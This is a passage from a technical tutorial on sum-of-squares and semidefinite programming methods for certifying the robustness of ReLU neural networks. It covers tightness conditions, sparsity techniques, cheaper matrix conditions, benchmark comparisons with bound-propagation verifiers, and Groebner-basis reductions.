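For one hidden layer with weight matrix W, Zhang proves tightness in two cases. The first is trivial, since the output at x̂ is already within ρ of the target. The second requires every component of the target to be positive. If ẑₘᵢₙ is the smallest component, the conditions are

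ρ < ẑₘᵢₙ/(2(1 + κ)) and ‖Wx̂ − ẑ‖∞ < ẑₘᵢₙ²/(2ρκ),

where κ = ‖W‖²‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞ measures how close the rows of W are to being linearly dependent. WWᵀ must be invertible, so the layer can't have more neurons than inputs. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

Adding a second layer usually makes the relaxation loose. Zhang's example is ReLU(ReLU(x)), which is the same function as ReLU(x). The relaxation replaces each variable with a vector, and it is tight when the optimal vectors all lie along one line. With one layer, the vector for the neuron's output has to lie in a ball around the target. With two layers, the vector for the first neuron's output only has to lie in a region bounded by a hyperboloid, which allows a shorter path off that line. In Zhang's tests on a convolutional network, the solutions had rank one for a single layer but never for two or more.

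In the original attack problem, a wrong label only has to score at least as high as the right one. This corresponds to a target ball of infinite radius, for which Zhang finds the relaxation generally loose. The claim "tight for one layer" therefore applies to the modified problem under conditions on the target. It doesn't contradict the running example, which has one layer and a gap of 0.414.

The shape of the input set also matters. If the square in the running example is replaced by the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1, the maximum is still 2, and the first level proves it:

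2 − y₁ − y₂ = ½(1 − x₁)² + ½x₂² + ¼(1 − t₁)² + ¼(1 − t₂)² + (1 − x₁² − x₂²) − h₁ − h₂.

A theorem in *SDP-CROWN* (2025) explains this result. It states that a semidefinite relaxation is exact for a layer that applies ReLU to each input separately, when the inputs form a ball centred at the origin. The running example's two weight vectors are perpendicular and equally long, so rotation and rescaling turn it into such a layer. The rotation leaves the disc unchanged but turns the square into a diamond.

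The 2025 paper by Azuma and colleagues gives conditions under which DeepSDP is tight for a single neuron and for one layer with an ellipsoid of inputs. For a box of inputs, their result requires a diagonal weight matrix, so no two neurons can share an input. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026) allow some sharing at the second level in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*. Each neuron whose sign is undecided may share inputs with at most one other, and the shared inputs must enter both neurons through the same weighted sum, up to a factor. Each neuron must also have enough unshared inputs to change its sign whatever values the shared inputs take. The running example fails these conditions because its neurons share both inputs through two different sums and have no unshared inputs. Trained networks with dense layers also fail them, since every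 neuron in the first layer typically receives every input.

### When the solver returns no certificate

An infeasible program proves nothing about the network, as Korda stresses for stability proofs. If c was fixed in advance, it helps to make it an unknown and minimise it. The solver then returns the best bound at that level, which shows how far the proof was from succeeding.

The moment matrix also contains a candidate counterexample. Its top row gives an average input, which is x = (1, 0) in the running example. Running the network on this input gives f = 2, so every claim with c < 2 is false, and only claims with c between 2 and 2.414 remain undecided. If the matrix has rank one, the average input attains the bound, so no higher level can improve the bound.

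Sometimes the solver stops with a numerical error instead. Interior-point solvers work best when some matrix satisfies all the inequalities strictly and has only positive eigenvalues. *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* (2025) studies networks where no such matrix exists. One cause is a neuron that interval arithmetic shows always outputs 0. Its interval constraint becomes y² ≤ 0, which forces a zero onto the diagonal of the matrix. Removing the neuron's variable fixes this.

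If the bound is merely loose, redundant constraints are the cheapest remedy because they leave the size of the matrix unchanged. The moment matrix shows which of them can help. In the running example, the matrix already satisfies the interval constraints yᵢ(2 − yᵢ) ≥ 0 and the slope bound for the two neurons, so adding these leaves the bound at 1 + √2. The triangles' upper edges don't help here either, though they can when a neuron's interval is not symmetric about zero. Products of two inequalities do help. Both factors of

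(1 + x₂)(y₁ − z₁) ≥ 0

are nonnegative in the network, but the average of the product over the two points above is about −0.293. Adding this constraint and its mirror image (1 − x₂)(y₂ − z₂) ≥ 0 lowers the bound to √10 − 1, about 2.162. With k = √10/4, the certificate is

√10 − 1 − y₁ − y₂ = k(y₁ + y₂ − x₁ − 1/k)² + k(y₁ − y₂ − x₂ − x₂/(2k))² + k(1 − x₁²) + ((2k − 1)²/(4k))(1 − x₂²) + (1 + x₂)(y₁ − z₁) + (1 − x₂)(y₂ − z₂) − 2k(h₁ + h₂).

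A list of m inequalities has m(m − 1)/2 such pairwise products, so on a larger network the user has to choose which to use. Newton and Papachristodoulou also vary the form of the certificate, using a nested family of tests in which greater accuracy takes more computing time.

Raising the level is the general remedy and the most expensive one. Splitting the problem into cases can be cheaper. In the running example, suppose the user fixes the signs of z₁ and z₂ and proves the bound separately for each of the four combinations. If both are nonnegative, then y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, and

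2 − 2x₁ = (1 − x₁)² + (1 − x₁²).

If only z₁ is positive, the output is x₁ + x₂, and 2 − x₁ − x₂ is the sum of 1 − x₁ and 1 − x₂, each of which has a certificate of the same kind. The case where only z₂ is positive is symmetric, and when neither is positive the output is 0. All four proofs are at the first level, and together they prove f ≤ 2, which no single certificate can do. With k undecided neurons there are up to 2ᵏ sign combinations, so on a larger network the user can split on only a few neurons and must rely on the relaxation for the rest.

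## How large a network the method can handle

A network that classifies handwritten digits might have 784 inputs, one for each pixel, and a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. With one variable per input and per neuron, the Gram matrix has 1,285 rows at the first level of the hierarchy and 826,255 at the second. At eight bytes per entry, the matrix takes up 13 megabytes at the first level and about 5.5 terabytes at the second. According to *SDP-CROWN*, the time to solve a semidefinite relaxation grows roughly with the cube of the matrix size, so the second level would take about 266 million times as long as the first. Proving robustness for one image requires solving nine of these semidefinite programs.

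To handle larger networks, researchers have split the matrix into blocks, left out monomials, solved the program less precisely, or replaced the eigenvalue condition with one that takes less computation.

### Splitting the matrix by layers

A neuron's constraints contain only its own output and the outputs of the previous layer, so variables from layers further apart never occur in the same constraint. The polynomial

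x₁² + 2x₁x₂ + 2x₂² + 2x₂x₃ + x₃²

has the same pattern, with no product of x₁ and x₃. Its Gram matrix has rows (1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 1) and (0, 1, 1). This is the sum of two two-by-two blocks of ones that overlap in the middle entry, and the polynomial equals (x₁ + x₂)² + (x₂ + x₃)². No square needs all three variables.

In general, such blocks can be found from a graph with one point per variable, where two variables are connected if some constraint contains both or the claim multiplies them. A clique is a set of variables that are all connected to one another. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more points has an edge that cuts across it, and adding edges can make any graph chordal. Newton and Papachristodoulou use a 1988 theorem about chordal graphs. If a matrix has no negative eigenvalues and is zero wherever the graph has no edge, it is a sum of smaller matrices without negative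 eigenvalues, one for each maximal clique. This technique is called correlative sparsity.

In a fully connected network, each clique consists of two neighbouring layers. Newton and Papachristodoulou tested a network with two inputs and five layers of eight ReLU neurons, which makes 42 variables. Its full second-level matrix would have 946 rows. After the split into cliques, the largest clique has 16 variables and a matrix with 153 rows.

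Yang and colleagues point out that the split doesn't change the bound at the first level. At higher levels it can weaken the bound, because it rules out squares that mix distant layers. The bounds still converge to the true optimum if the user adds suitable ball constraints.

Adding a layer adds one more clique (group of variables), while widening a layer enlarges the cliques, so the method handles deep networks better than wide ones. The network with 784 inputs and one hidden layer has only one pair of layers, so splitting it this way doesn't make the problem smaller. Yang and colleagues group the variables differently for their binary networks, which have 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 500 neurons. Each group contains the whole first hidden layer plus either one pixel or one neuron of the second hidden layer. This gives 1,284 groups of 501 variables each, whereas grouping by neighbouring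 layers would put 1,284 variables into a single group. The actual programs can be smaller because neurons with the same sign for every allowed input are removed.

### Leaving out monomials

Term sparsity applies the same idea to monomials. For x⁴ + x² + 1, the usual basis is 1, x and x². The products 1·x and x·x² don't occur in the polynomial, so the matrix can be split into a one-by-one block for x and a two-by-two block for 1 and x². Newton and Papachristodoulou combine term sparsity with the split by layers, using the software package TSSOS.

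The user can also apply the second level to only some of the variables. The program keeps one first-level matrix for the whole network and adds a second-level matrix for each of several small groups of variables. A group of ten variables needs a 66-row matrix. By the cubic rule, a hundred such groups would add less than 2 per cent to the computation for the 1,285-row matrix. The resulting bound lies between those of the two full levels.

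Bounding Lipschitz constants calls for such a mixture of levels. With two hidden layers, the polynomial to be bounded has degree three, so a first-level certificate cannot include its highest-degree terms. Chen and colleagues used mixed levels in 2020. In the same year, Latorre, Rolland and Cevher used missing connections between neurons to reduce the size of their optimization programs for Lipschitz constants. Newton and Papachristodoulou cite both works as scalable ways to compute these constants.

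More recently, *Neural Sum-of-Squares* (2025) used a Transformer (the architecture behind large language models) to predict a small basis of monomials for a polynomial's Gram matrix. A greedy procedure then adds monomials until the basis meets some necessary conditions. If the semidefinite program still fails, the method adds more monomials in order of a learned score and solves it again. A bad prediction slows the method but cannot lead to a false proof, because a certificate with fewer monomials is still an identity that anyone can check. The method saves no time when the polynomial is not a sum of squares, because it then has to try every candidate monomial before stopping. Using the method to verify a neural network would also take an extra step, because the certificate for a network also needs monomials for each multiplier.

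### First-order solvers

Standard interior-point solvers are accurate, but each step requires solving a large system of linear equations. Ahmadi and colleagues describe first-order solvers that avoid this by alternating between two simpler operations, setting the matrix's negative eigenvalues to zero and adjusting its entries to match the polynomial's coefficients. The adjustment takes little computation because each equation involves only a few entries. For polynomials of degree six in 16 variables, only about one in 75,000 coefficients in these equations is nonzero.

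The fastest of these first-order solvers took 2.4 seconds on the 20-variable problem that took SeDuMi half an hour. Its optimal values were within 0.05 per cent of SeDuMi's across the test problems. An error of that size rarely matters for the bound itself, but a certificate has to be an exact identity. First-order solvers stop when the equations hold approximately, so their output needs more correction before it counts as a proof.

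Dathathri and colleagues published the best-known solver of this kind for networks in 2020. It adjusts the multipliers using gradients from automatic differentiation, as network training does with weights. Any multipliers give a valid bound after a correction for the Gram matrix's most negative eigenvalue, so the solver can stop early. Yang and colleagues credit it with making the verification of high-dimensional models efficient. However, *SDP-CROWN* reports that even with the best solvers and hardware acceleration, semidefinite relaxations still take too much computation to be practical for networks with more than 10,000 neurons.

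### Cheaper conditions on the matrix

Ahmadi and colleagues also present two conditions on the Gram matrix that are stricter than having no negative eigenvalues but easier to impose. One is diagonal dominance, which requires each diagonal entry of the symmetric matrix to be at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A polynomial with such a Gram matrix is called DSOS, and a linear program can search for the matrix. The certificate contains only squares of single monomials and squares of sums or differences of two monomials, each with a nonnegative weight.

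A polynomial is SDSOS if multiplying its Gram matrix on both sides by some diagonal matrix with positive entries makes it diagonally dominant. Each square may still contain only two monomials, but now with any coefficients. Finding these squares requires solving a second-order cone program, which is harder than a linear program but easier than a semidefinite one.

The Gram matrix of 2x² + 2x + 1 − γ has rows (1 − γ, 1) and (1, 2). Diagonal dominance requires 1 − γ ≥ 1, so the DSOS bound is 0, although the true minimum of 2x² + 2x + 1 is ½. The SDSOS bound is ½ because the scaled condition is no stricter than the eigenvalue condition for 2 × 2 matrices.

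On larger matrices SDSOS loses accuracy too. In the running example, its first-level bound is 4, which is no better than interval arithmetic. The certificate for the first neuron is

2 − y₁ = (1 − y₁/2)² + ½(x₁ − y₁/2)² + ½(x₂ − y₁/2)² + ½(1 − x₁²) + ½(1 − x₂²) − ½h₁,

and a similar one for the second neuron brings the total to 4. The dual program shows that this is the best possible result. It checks the moment matrix only two variables at a time, and a matrix that gives both outputs an average of 2 passes every check.

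The loss depends on the basis. The certificate for 1 + √2 in the previous section contains the squares of 1 − x₁, √2 − t₁ and √2 − t₂, where tᵢ = 2yᵢ − zᵢ. Each of these three expressions has only two terms if t₁ and t₂ replace y₁ and y₂ in the basis, so an SDSOS program in that basis proves the full first-level bound. Ahmadi and colleagues describe an algorithm that searches for a good basis. In each round, it solves a DSOS or SDSOS program, factors the resulting Gram matrix, and uses the factor to define the next basis.

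Without such improvements the loss can be large. Ahmadi and colleagues report lower bounds for random polynomials of degree four on the unit sphere:

| Variables | DSOS | SDSOS | SOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −10.96 (0.4 s) | −10.43 (0.5 s) | −3.26 (5.6 s) |
| 25 | −26.45 (15.5 s) | −25.79 (8.7 s) | −3.71 (1,069 s) |
| 40 | −62.30 (10.7 s) | −61.25 (18.7 s) | out of memory |

Another algorithm in the tutorial starts from the DSOS program and adds one new square per round. With 25 variables, it reached −20.08 after ten minutes, far from the SOS bound of −3.71. Hamza Fawzi also proved that semidefinite programs made only of two-by-two blocks, however many, cannot exactly represent even the nonnegative polynomials of degree four in one variable. How closely such programs can approximate SOS polynomials was an open question when the tutorial appeared in 2017.

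A bound that is several times too low usually cannot prove a network robust, because the proof needs the bound to have the correct sign. The conditions that take little compute are therefore more useful as a starting point for refinement than as a replacement for SOS.

### Sparse programs on deep, narrow networks

In their 2023 study, Newton and Papachristodoulou compared their sparse method with two other semidefinite verifiers, DeepSDP and LayerSDP, and with two tools based on bound propagation, DeepPoly and α,β-CROWN. They ran the tests on a four-core processor with 16 GB of memory, using networks with random rather than trained weights.

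On the network with five layers of eight ReLU neurons, constant multipliers gave the same bounds as DeepSDP. They took 3.3 seconds, compared with 3.9 for DeepSDP and 15.5 for LayerSDP. With multipliers of degree two, the bounds were close to the true range of outputs, but the program took 688 seconds. α,β-CROWN and DeepPoly gave looser bounds, in 4.7 seconds and 0.02 seconds respectively.

In a sigmoid network with five layers of 25 neurons, a pair of layers has 50 variables, and its second-level matrix can have up to 1,326 rows, which was too computationally demanding. With constant multipliers, the sparse method took 71 seconds, about twice as long as α,β-CROWN, but gave tighter bounds. On a tanh network with twelve layers of five neurons, it took 2.0 seconds with constant multipliers and 462 seconds with degree-two multipliers, while α,β-CROWN took 208 seconds.

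The study also measured how the time grows with depth, on networks with two neurons per layer and up to several hundred layers. For ReLU, the sparse method with constant multipliers was much faster than the other semidefinite verifiers and scaled about as well as α,β-CROWN, which had numerical errors beyond 400 layers. For sigmoid and tanh, it scaled much better than α,β-CROWN.

These results show that the split by layers works, but they provide little evidence about trained image classifiers. The networks in the accuracy tests had only two inputs, and their shapes suited the method. The comparison with α,β-CROWN used a 2021 algorithm on a machine with no graphics processor listed, and that tool gets much of its speed from graphics processors.

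### Binary networks trained on images

In 2024, Yang and colleagues tested two trained binary networks that take full images as input, each with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 500 neurons. They used the first 100 handwritten digits of the test set. Their program stays at the first level and adds redundant constraints to compensate. They prove that the plain first-level relaxation can be worse than a linear program, and that adding the constraints prevents this.

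They compared it with the linear program and with mixed-integer programming, an exact method that searches over the possible signs of the neurons. The exact solver had 600 seconds per image. For the network with more zero weights, the results were:

| Allowed change | Linear program: proved | SDP: proved | SDP: mean time | Exact: proved | Exact: disproved | Exact: mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
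| 0.25 per pixel | 83 | 91 | 3.6 s | 95 | 3 | 0.04 s |
| 0.5 per pixel | 31 | 60 | 6.7 s | 94 | 4 | 1.2 s |
| 1 per pixel | 1 | 21 | 10.8 s | 50 | 15 | 252 s |
| 1.5 per pixel | 0 | 6 | 38.3 s | 12 | 20 | 428 s |
| Ball of radius 20/255 | – | 36 | 19.5 s | 30 | 4 | 447 s |
| Ball of radius 30/255 | – | 13 | 34.2 s | 6 | 4 | 556 s |

The per-pixel changes are in grey levels out of 255, so even the largest is invisible to a person. For these changes, the exact solver always proved more images robust than the SDP did, and it also found counterexamples. The SDP was much faster on the harder cases but left most of them undecided. For the two larger Euclidean balls, which limit the total squared change over all pixels, the SDP proved more images robust than the exact solver and was much faster.

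Yang and colleagues suggest using their relaxation inside an exact solver, in place of the linear programs that such solvers use to discard cases. The table supports the idea, since at a change of 0.5 the SDP verified almost twice as many images as the linear program. The SDP would have to discard enough additional cases to make up for the extra seconds it takes.

### Bound propagation and case splitting

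Bound propagation encloses each activation function between two straight lines and substitutes these lines backwards through the layers. This gives a linear function of the inputs that bounds the output, and its maximum over a box is easy to compute. In the running example, the method gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, which leads to the same bound of 3 as the triangle relaxation but takes only a few additions and multiplications.

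Branch and bound then splits the problem into cases by the signs of the neurons' inputs, as in the proof that f ≤ 2 in the previous section. The number of cases can still grow exponentially, but with bound propagation each case takes little computation, and a graphics processor can handle many at once.

α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, is built on this combination. It chooses the slopes of the lines by gradient ascent and includes the sign constraints from each split in the propagation. Its developers' description in the report by Ladner and colleagues also lists cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that remove impossible points, and mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. It mentions no semidefinite program. Ten of the thirteen ranked tools ran on a machine with a graphics processor.

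The competition's benchmarks show what sizes of network these tools now attempt. They include image classifiers with 17 to 19 convolutional layers, for which each query has a limit of 100 seconds. The largest network described is VGG16, with 138 million parameters, and some of its queries allow changes to all 150,528 input values. A first-level Gram matrix for those inputs alone, leaving out the neurons, would take up about 181 gigabytes, while the machine that most teams chose has 128 gigabytes of memory. The benchmarks may include properties that no tool can prove, and the α,β-CROWN team left many easy queries out of the benchmarks it proposed.

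### An SDP bound inside bound propagation

Bound propagation is known to give loose bounds when the inputs lie in a Euclidean ball, because it first encloses the ball in a box. With n inputs, the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. *SDP-CROWN* avoids the box by keeping the slopes from bound propagation but computing the constant term of each linear bound from a semidefinite relaxation of the ball. This relaxation has a closed-form solution with one extra parameter per layer, so the verifier doesn't have to store or factor a large matrix.

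The running example on the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1 shows the difference. Each zᵢ lies between −√2 and √2, and ordinary bound propagation gives

y₁ + y₂ ≤ x₁ + √2 ≤ 1 + √2.

The constant √2 comes from letting |z₁| and |z₂| both reach √2 at once. On the disc, z₁² + z₂² is at most 2, so |z₁| + |z₂| is at most 2. SDP-CROWN replaces √2 with 1, which gives x₁ + 1 ≤ 2, the true maximum. For a single ReLU layer with a ball centred at the origin, the new constant is the best possible for the given slopes and can be up to √n times smaller than the old one.

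In the experiments, verified accuracy is the share of 200 test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. An attack that searches for counterexamples gives an upper limit. The table shows four of the nine networks, two trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and two on small colour photographs (CIFAR-10):

| Network | Upper limit | SDP-CROWN | Best result with case splits | Product of layer norms | Full SDP |
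|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 54% | 32.5% (2.5 s) | 41% (173 s) | 29% (0.02 s) | 53% (0.3 h) |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 84.5% | 81.5% (12 s) | 19.5% (248 s) | 77.5% (0.1 s) | too slow |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-C | 47% | 42.5% (10 s) | 36% (101 s) | 36.5% (0.2 s) | too slow |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 72.5% | 63.5% (73 s) | 6% (286 s) | 47.5% (1.2 s) | too slow |

The last network has about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. Huan Zhang co-leads the α,β-CROWN team and is an author of *SDP-CROWN*, so the low figures for bound propagation are unlikely to come from poor use of the tool.

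The product of layer norms is a crude Lipschitz constant that takes about a second or less to compute. It does well here because the researchers retrained all the networks to have small Lipschitz constants. On the small convolutional MNIST network, a Lipschitz constant from a semidefinite program took 0.9 hours to compute and raised the verified accuracy only from 77.5 to 78.5 per cent. SDP-CROWN's advantage might differ on networks with ordinary training. All these tests use Euclidean balls of inputs. SDP-CROWN's improvement doesn't apply to a box of inputs, because the enclosing step loses nothing in that case.

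The full SDP finished only on the fully connected network, where it proved 53 per cent of the images robust out of a possible 54 per cent. SDP-CROWN proved 32.5 per cent. Its closed-form bound treats one layer at a time, while the full SDP links all the layers. On this network, the full SDP took about 18 minutes per image and SDP-CROWN took a few seconds.

### When an SOS program is worth its cost

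For a large image classifier with a separate interval for each pixel, bound propagation with case splits is the better choice. For a Euclidean ball, SDP-CROWN is worth trying first. An SOS program becomes reasonable when these tools leave a query undecided and the network is small, or when most of its neurons have a fixed sign on the input set. At the first level, it may be able to handle a network with several hundred undecided neurons. At the second level, the practical limit in Newton and Papachristodoulou's experiments was between 16 and 50 variables for one pair of layers on a desktop computer.

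The type of claim also matters. SOS programs accept polynomial constraints directly, so they suit problems where a quadratic equation links the inputs, such as a fixed total energy, or where the claim bounds the product of two outputs. They also suit claims that one certificate can prove for a whole region, which is why much of the work on them concerns controllers with few state variables. A robustness proof covers only one image. A 688-second program is acceptable for one safety-critical bound, but a thousand images would take almost eight days, even at one program per image.

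## Replacing equation multipliers with quotient-ring arithmetic

In the certificates so far, every equation hⱼ = 0 has an unknown multiplier λⱼ. At the second level, a network with 2 inputs and 10 ReLU neurons has ten multipliers with 91 coefficients each, or 910 unknown coefficients in total. Instead of using multipliers, we can treat each equation as a rule for rewriting polynomials, and compare the two sides of the certificate only after applying the rules.

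### Substituting instead of multiplying

Shen and Tedrake (2020), in *Sampling Quotient-Ring Sum-of-Squares Programs for Scalable Verification of Nonlinear Systems*, illustrate the idea with the claim that x + 1 = 0 implies x² − 1 ≤ 0. The usual certificate has the form

1 − x² = σ + λ(x + 1),

where σ is a sum of squares. If λ is a constant, σ has to equal −x² − λx + 1 − λ, which is negative for large x, so no certificate exists. The multiplier λ = 1 − x works, with σ = 0. Substituting −1 for x gives the result without any multiplier, because 1 − x² becomes 0. The usual form fails here only if the user restricts λ to constants. A program that allows terms of degree two would find λ = 1 − x.

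The general version of this substitution needs two definitions. The ideal generated by h₁, …, hₛ is the set of all combinations λ₁h₁ + … + λₛhₛ with polynomial coefficients. In the quotient ring, two polynomials f and g count as equal, written f ≡ g, if f − g belongs to the ideal. In the example, x ≡ −1, so every polynomial equals a constant. A quotient-ring certificate for p on K is a relation

p ≡ σ₀ + σ₁g₁ + … + σₘgₘ,

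where the σᵢ are sums of squares as before. It proves that p is nonnegative on K because the two sides have the same value wherever the equations hold.

The one-neuron proof shows what changes. The claim was 2y − x ≤ 1 for y = ReLU(x) and |x| ≤ 1, and its certificate used the multiplier −2 for the equation y(y − x) = 0. In the quotient ring that equation reads y² ≡ xy, so

(1 + x − 2y)² = 1 + x² + 4y² + 2x − 4y − 4xy ≡ 1 + x² + 2x − 4y.

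Half of this plus ½(1 − x²) is 1 + x − 2y, which completes the proof:

1 + x − 2y ≡ ½(1 + x − 2y)² + ½(1 − x²).

The multiplier −2 has disappeared. The multiplier ½ remains because it belongs to an inequality.

### Gröbner bases

With several equations, the result of rewriting can depend on which rule is applied first. Take xy + 1 = 0 and y² − 1 = 0, whose solutions are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The rules are xy → −1 and y² → 1. The first rule turns xy² into −y, and the second turns it into x. Neither result can be simplified further, so a computer comparing them would wrongly conclude that they differ in the quotient ring.

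A Gröbner basis is a set of equations for which rewriting a given polynomial always produces the same result, called its normal form. Whether a set is a Gröbner basis depends on the order of the monomials, which determines each equation's leading term, the one that the rule replaces. A graded order puts monomials of higher total degree first and breaks ties with a ranking of the variables. Rewriting stops when no leading term divides any remaining term. Two polynomials are equal in the quotient ring exactly when they have the same normal form.

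Bruno Buchberger's algorithm computes such a basis by looking for conflicts like the one above. For each pair of equations, it takes the smallest monomial that both leading terms divide, rewrites it both ways and simplifies the difference. If the result is not zero, the algorithm adds it as a new equation and checks the new pairs. In the example, the conflict over xy² adds x + y = 0. The equation xy + 1 = 0 then follows from the other two, so the Gröbner basis is x + y = 0 and y² − 1 = 0. The algorithm can skip any pair whose leading terms have no variable in common, because such a pair never produces a new equation, and this shortcut will matter for ReLU networks.

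Existing software automates these steps. *Sparse Polynomial Optimization* (2022) describes how the package TSSOS replaces monomials by their normal forms when it builds a semidefinite program. For binary variables, which satisfy x² = 1, it needs to track only whether each exponent is odd or even. *Sums of squares in Macaulay2* (2018) presents a package that searches for sums of squares in a quotient ring, within the computer algebra system Macaulay2.

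### How the two certificates compare

*Sampling Algebraic Varieties for Sum of Squares Programs* (Cifuentes and Parrilo, 2017) compares equation-based and quotient-ring certificates at the same degree limit. Dropping the terms λⱼhⱼ turns any equation-based certificate into a quotient-ring certificate, so quotient-ring certificates are at least as strong.

It can be strictly stronger. In the example with xy + 1 = 0 and y² − 1 = 0, the sum x + y is zero at both solutions, so the claim x + y ≥ 0 is true. At the first level, the equation multipliers are constants α and β, and

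x + y − α(xy + 1) − β(y² − 1)

would have to be a sum of squares. That is impossible, since it contains x but not x². The equation-based proof is x + y = y(xy + 1) − x(y² − 1), whose terms have degree three. In the quotient ring, x + y ≡ 0 and there is nothing left to prove.

This advantage disappears if the original equations already form a Gröbner basis for a graded order. *On the Bit Size of Sum-of-Squares Proofs for Symmetric Formulations* (Bortolotti, Mastrolilli and colleagues, 2025) proves that a quotient-ring certificate can then be converted back into an ordinary one of the same degree. Rewriting in a graded order never raises the degree, so recording what each step subtracts gives multipliers within the original degree limit. Both programs then give the same bounds, and the quotient ring only makes the program smaller.

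Cifuentes and Parrilo show the difference in size on the rotation matrices of the plane. With rows (a, b) and (c, d), such a matrix satisfies

a² + c² = 1, b² + d² = 1, ab + cd = 0, ad − bc = 1.

The claim is that 4c − 2ad − 2bc + 3 is never negative. The equation-based program has a 5 × 5 Gram matrix and four multipliers with five coefficients each, which makes 35 unknowns. A Gröbner basis reduces the equations to a = d, b = −c and c² + d² = 1. The Gram matrix then needs only the monomials 1, c and d, so it is 3 × 3 with six unknowns. The polynomial's normal form is 4c − 4d² + 5, which is also the normal form of (2c + 1)².

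The Gram matrix has as many rows as there are linearly independent polynomials of degree at most d in the quotient ring. According to Cifuentes and Parrilo, for a fixed variety this number grows like d raised to the dimension of the variety, while the number of rows in the usual Gram matrix grows like d raised to the number of variables. For example, rotations of the plane are described by four variables but form a variety of dimension one, so the number of rows grows like d instead of d⁴.

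### Polynomials that vanish but are not in the ideal

Some polynomials are zero at every solution of the equations but don't belong to the ideal. The simplest example is the polynomial x with the equation x² = 0. It is zero at the only solution, x = 0, but it is not a multiple of x². A certificate for x ≥ 0 would need a sum of squares equal to x − λx². No λ works, because this expression has the same sign as x close to zero, so it is negative for small negative x. Working in the quotient ring doesn't help, because x and 0 are still different elements there.

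The radical of an ideal consists of all polynomials that have some power in the ideal. For example, the radical of the ideal generated by x² contains x. By Hilbert's Nullstellensatz, the radical contains exactly the polynomials that vanish on the ideal's whole complex variety. The sampling method works modulo the radical, which gives the strongest certificates that depend only on this variety. Computing the radical symbolically takes a further step after computing the Gröbner basis.

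If only real solutions matter, even the radical can be too small. Nezvadovitz and Rosen (2026), in *Practical Semialgebraic Optimization via Sparse Sample-Based Sum-of-Squares Programming*, point out that the unit circle is the real solution set of both x² + y² − 1 = 0 and x⁴ + x²y² + y² − 1 = 0. The second polynomial is the first multiplied by x² + 1, which has complex zeros but no real ones. Its complex variety therefore also contains the lines x = i and x = −i, on which x² + y² − 1 is not identically zero. So the choice of equations can affect a proof even when the real set stays the same. Nezvadovitz and Rosen say that users of the traditional method typically add redundant equations to enlarge the ideal.

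### When the Gröbner basis is too expensive

Shen and Tedrake consider the quotient-ring program strictly better in theory, but they name one practical drawback, which is that a Gröbner basis is difficult to find. Each equation that Buchberger's algorithm adds creates new pairs to check, and the added equations can have higher degrees and many more terms.

Cifuentes and Parrilo measured this cost on a desktop computer with about 16 GB of memory. One of their test problems is the weighted orthogonal Procrustes problem, which asks for the n × k matrix X with orthonormal columns that makes AXC as close as possible to a given matrix B. The other is a version of the trace ratio problem, an optimisation over k-dimensional subspaces of an n-dimensional space. They computed the Gröbner bases with Macaulay2 and compared the time with that of solving the larger, equation-based semidefinite program:

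| Problem | n, k | Gröbner basis | Equation-based SDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procrustes | 5, 3 | 0.03 s | 0.65 s |
| Procrustes | 6, 4 | 9.94 s | 1.18 s |
| Procrustes | 7, 5 | out of memory | 3.56 s |
| Procrustes | 10, 8 | out of memory | 124 s |
| Trace ratio | 7, 5 | 6.04 s | 3.62 s |
| Trace ratio | 8, 6 | 488 s | 9.06 s |
| Trace ratio | 9, 7 | out of memory | 23.8 s |

For n = 7 and k = 5, the Procrustes problem has only 35 variables. Macaulay2 ran out of memory preparing a smaller program for it, while the larger program took less than four seconds. Newer software might get further than this 2017 test did, but probably not much further, since the time jumped from 0.03 to 9.94 seconds with one step up in size.

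Even a known Gröbner basis can be too large to be practical. One is known for the n × n matrices with Xⁿ = 0, but Cifuentes and Parrilo note that it contains more than n! terms, so rewriting a large polynomial with it is impractical.

A partial reduction by hand can still be worthwhile. *PnP* (2026), on finding a camera's position and orientation from the image positions of known points, derives three linear equations for each block of its program, which shrink the block from 37 rows to 34. It recommends the full method only where a Gröbner basis is easy to obtain.

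### ReLU networks come with a Gröbner basis

For a ReLU network no computation is necessary. Number the neurons from the first layer to the last, and choose a graded order that ranks later neurons above earlier ones and all neurons above the inputs. Neuron i has the equation

yᵢ² − yᵢzᵢ = 0,

where zᵢ is a weighted sum of earlier variables plus a constant. Every term of yᵢzᵢ is therefore yᵢ times an earlier variable, or a multiple of yᵢ alone. All of these come after yᵢ² in the order, so yᵢ² is the leading term. The leading terms of two different neurons have no variable in common, and by the shortcut above no pair produces a new equation. The network's equations are already a Gröbner basis, however many layers it has.

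The ranking of the variables affects whether the algorithm has to add equations. In the running example, placing x₁ above the neurons makes x₁y₁ and x₁y₂ the leading terms. Because these terms share x₁, pairing their equations produces the cubic equation y₁y₂(2x₂ − y₁ + y₂) = 0, which the algorithm has to add.

With the right monomial order, the normal form of a polynomial comes from replacing yᵢ² with yᵢzᵢ until no neuron's output appears squared. Since this order is graded, the result of Bortolotti and colleagues applies, and the argument also covers inequality terms. Working in the quotient ring therefore gives exactly the same bounds as using equation multipliers, including the first-level bound of 1 + √2 for the running example.

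The gain is in size. With n inputs and m neurons, the first-level basis contains 1 and the n + m variables. None of these is a square, so the Gram matrix doesn't shrink. At half-degree 2, the m monomials yᵢ² drop out, which leaves

C(n + m + 2, 2) − m

rows. For 2 inputs and 10 neurons, that is 81 instead of 91. For 10 inputs and 40 neurons it is 1,286 instead of 1,326, a saving of only 3 per cent, because the number of monomials grows quadratically with the number of neurons. Half-degree 3 saves more, since each yᵢ² also takes its multiples with it. The smaller network then needs 325 rows instead of 455.

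Counting only rows understates the benefit. If the 2 inputs lie in a square and each neuron has its two ReLU inequalities, the second-level programs for the 10-neuron network compare as follows:

| | With equation multipliers | In the quotient ring |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of the main Gram matrix | 91 | 81 |
| Unknowns in that matrix | 4,186 | 3,321 |
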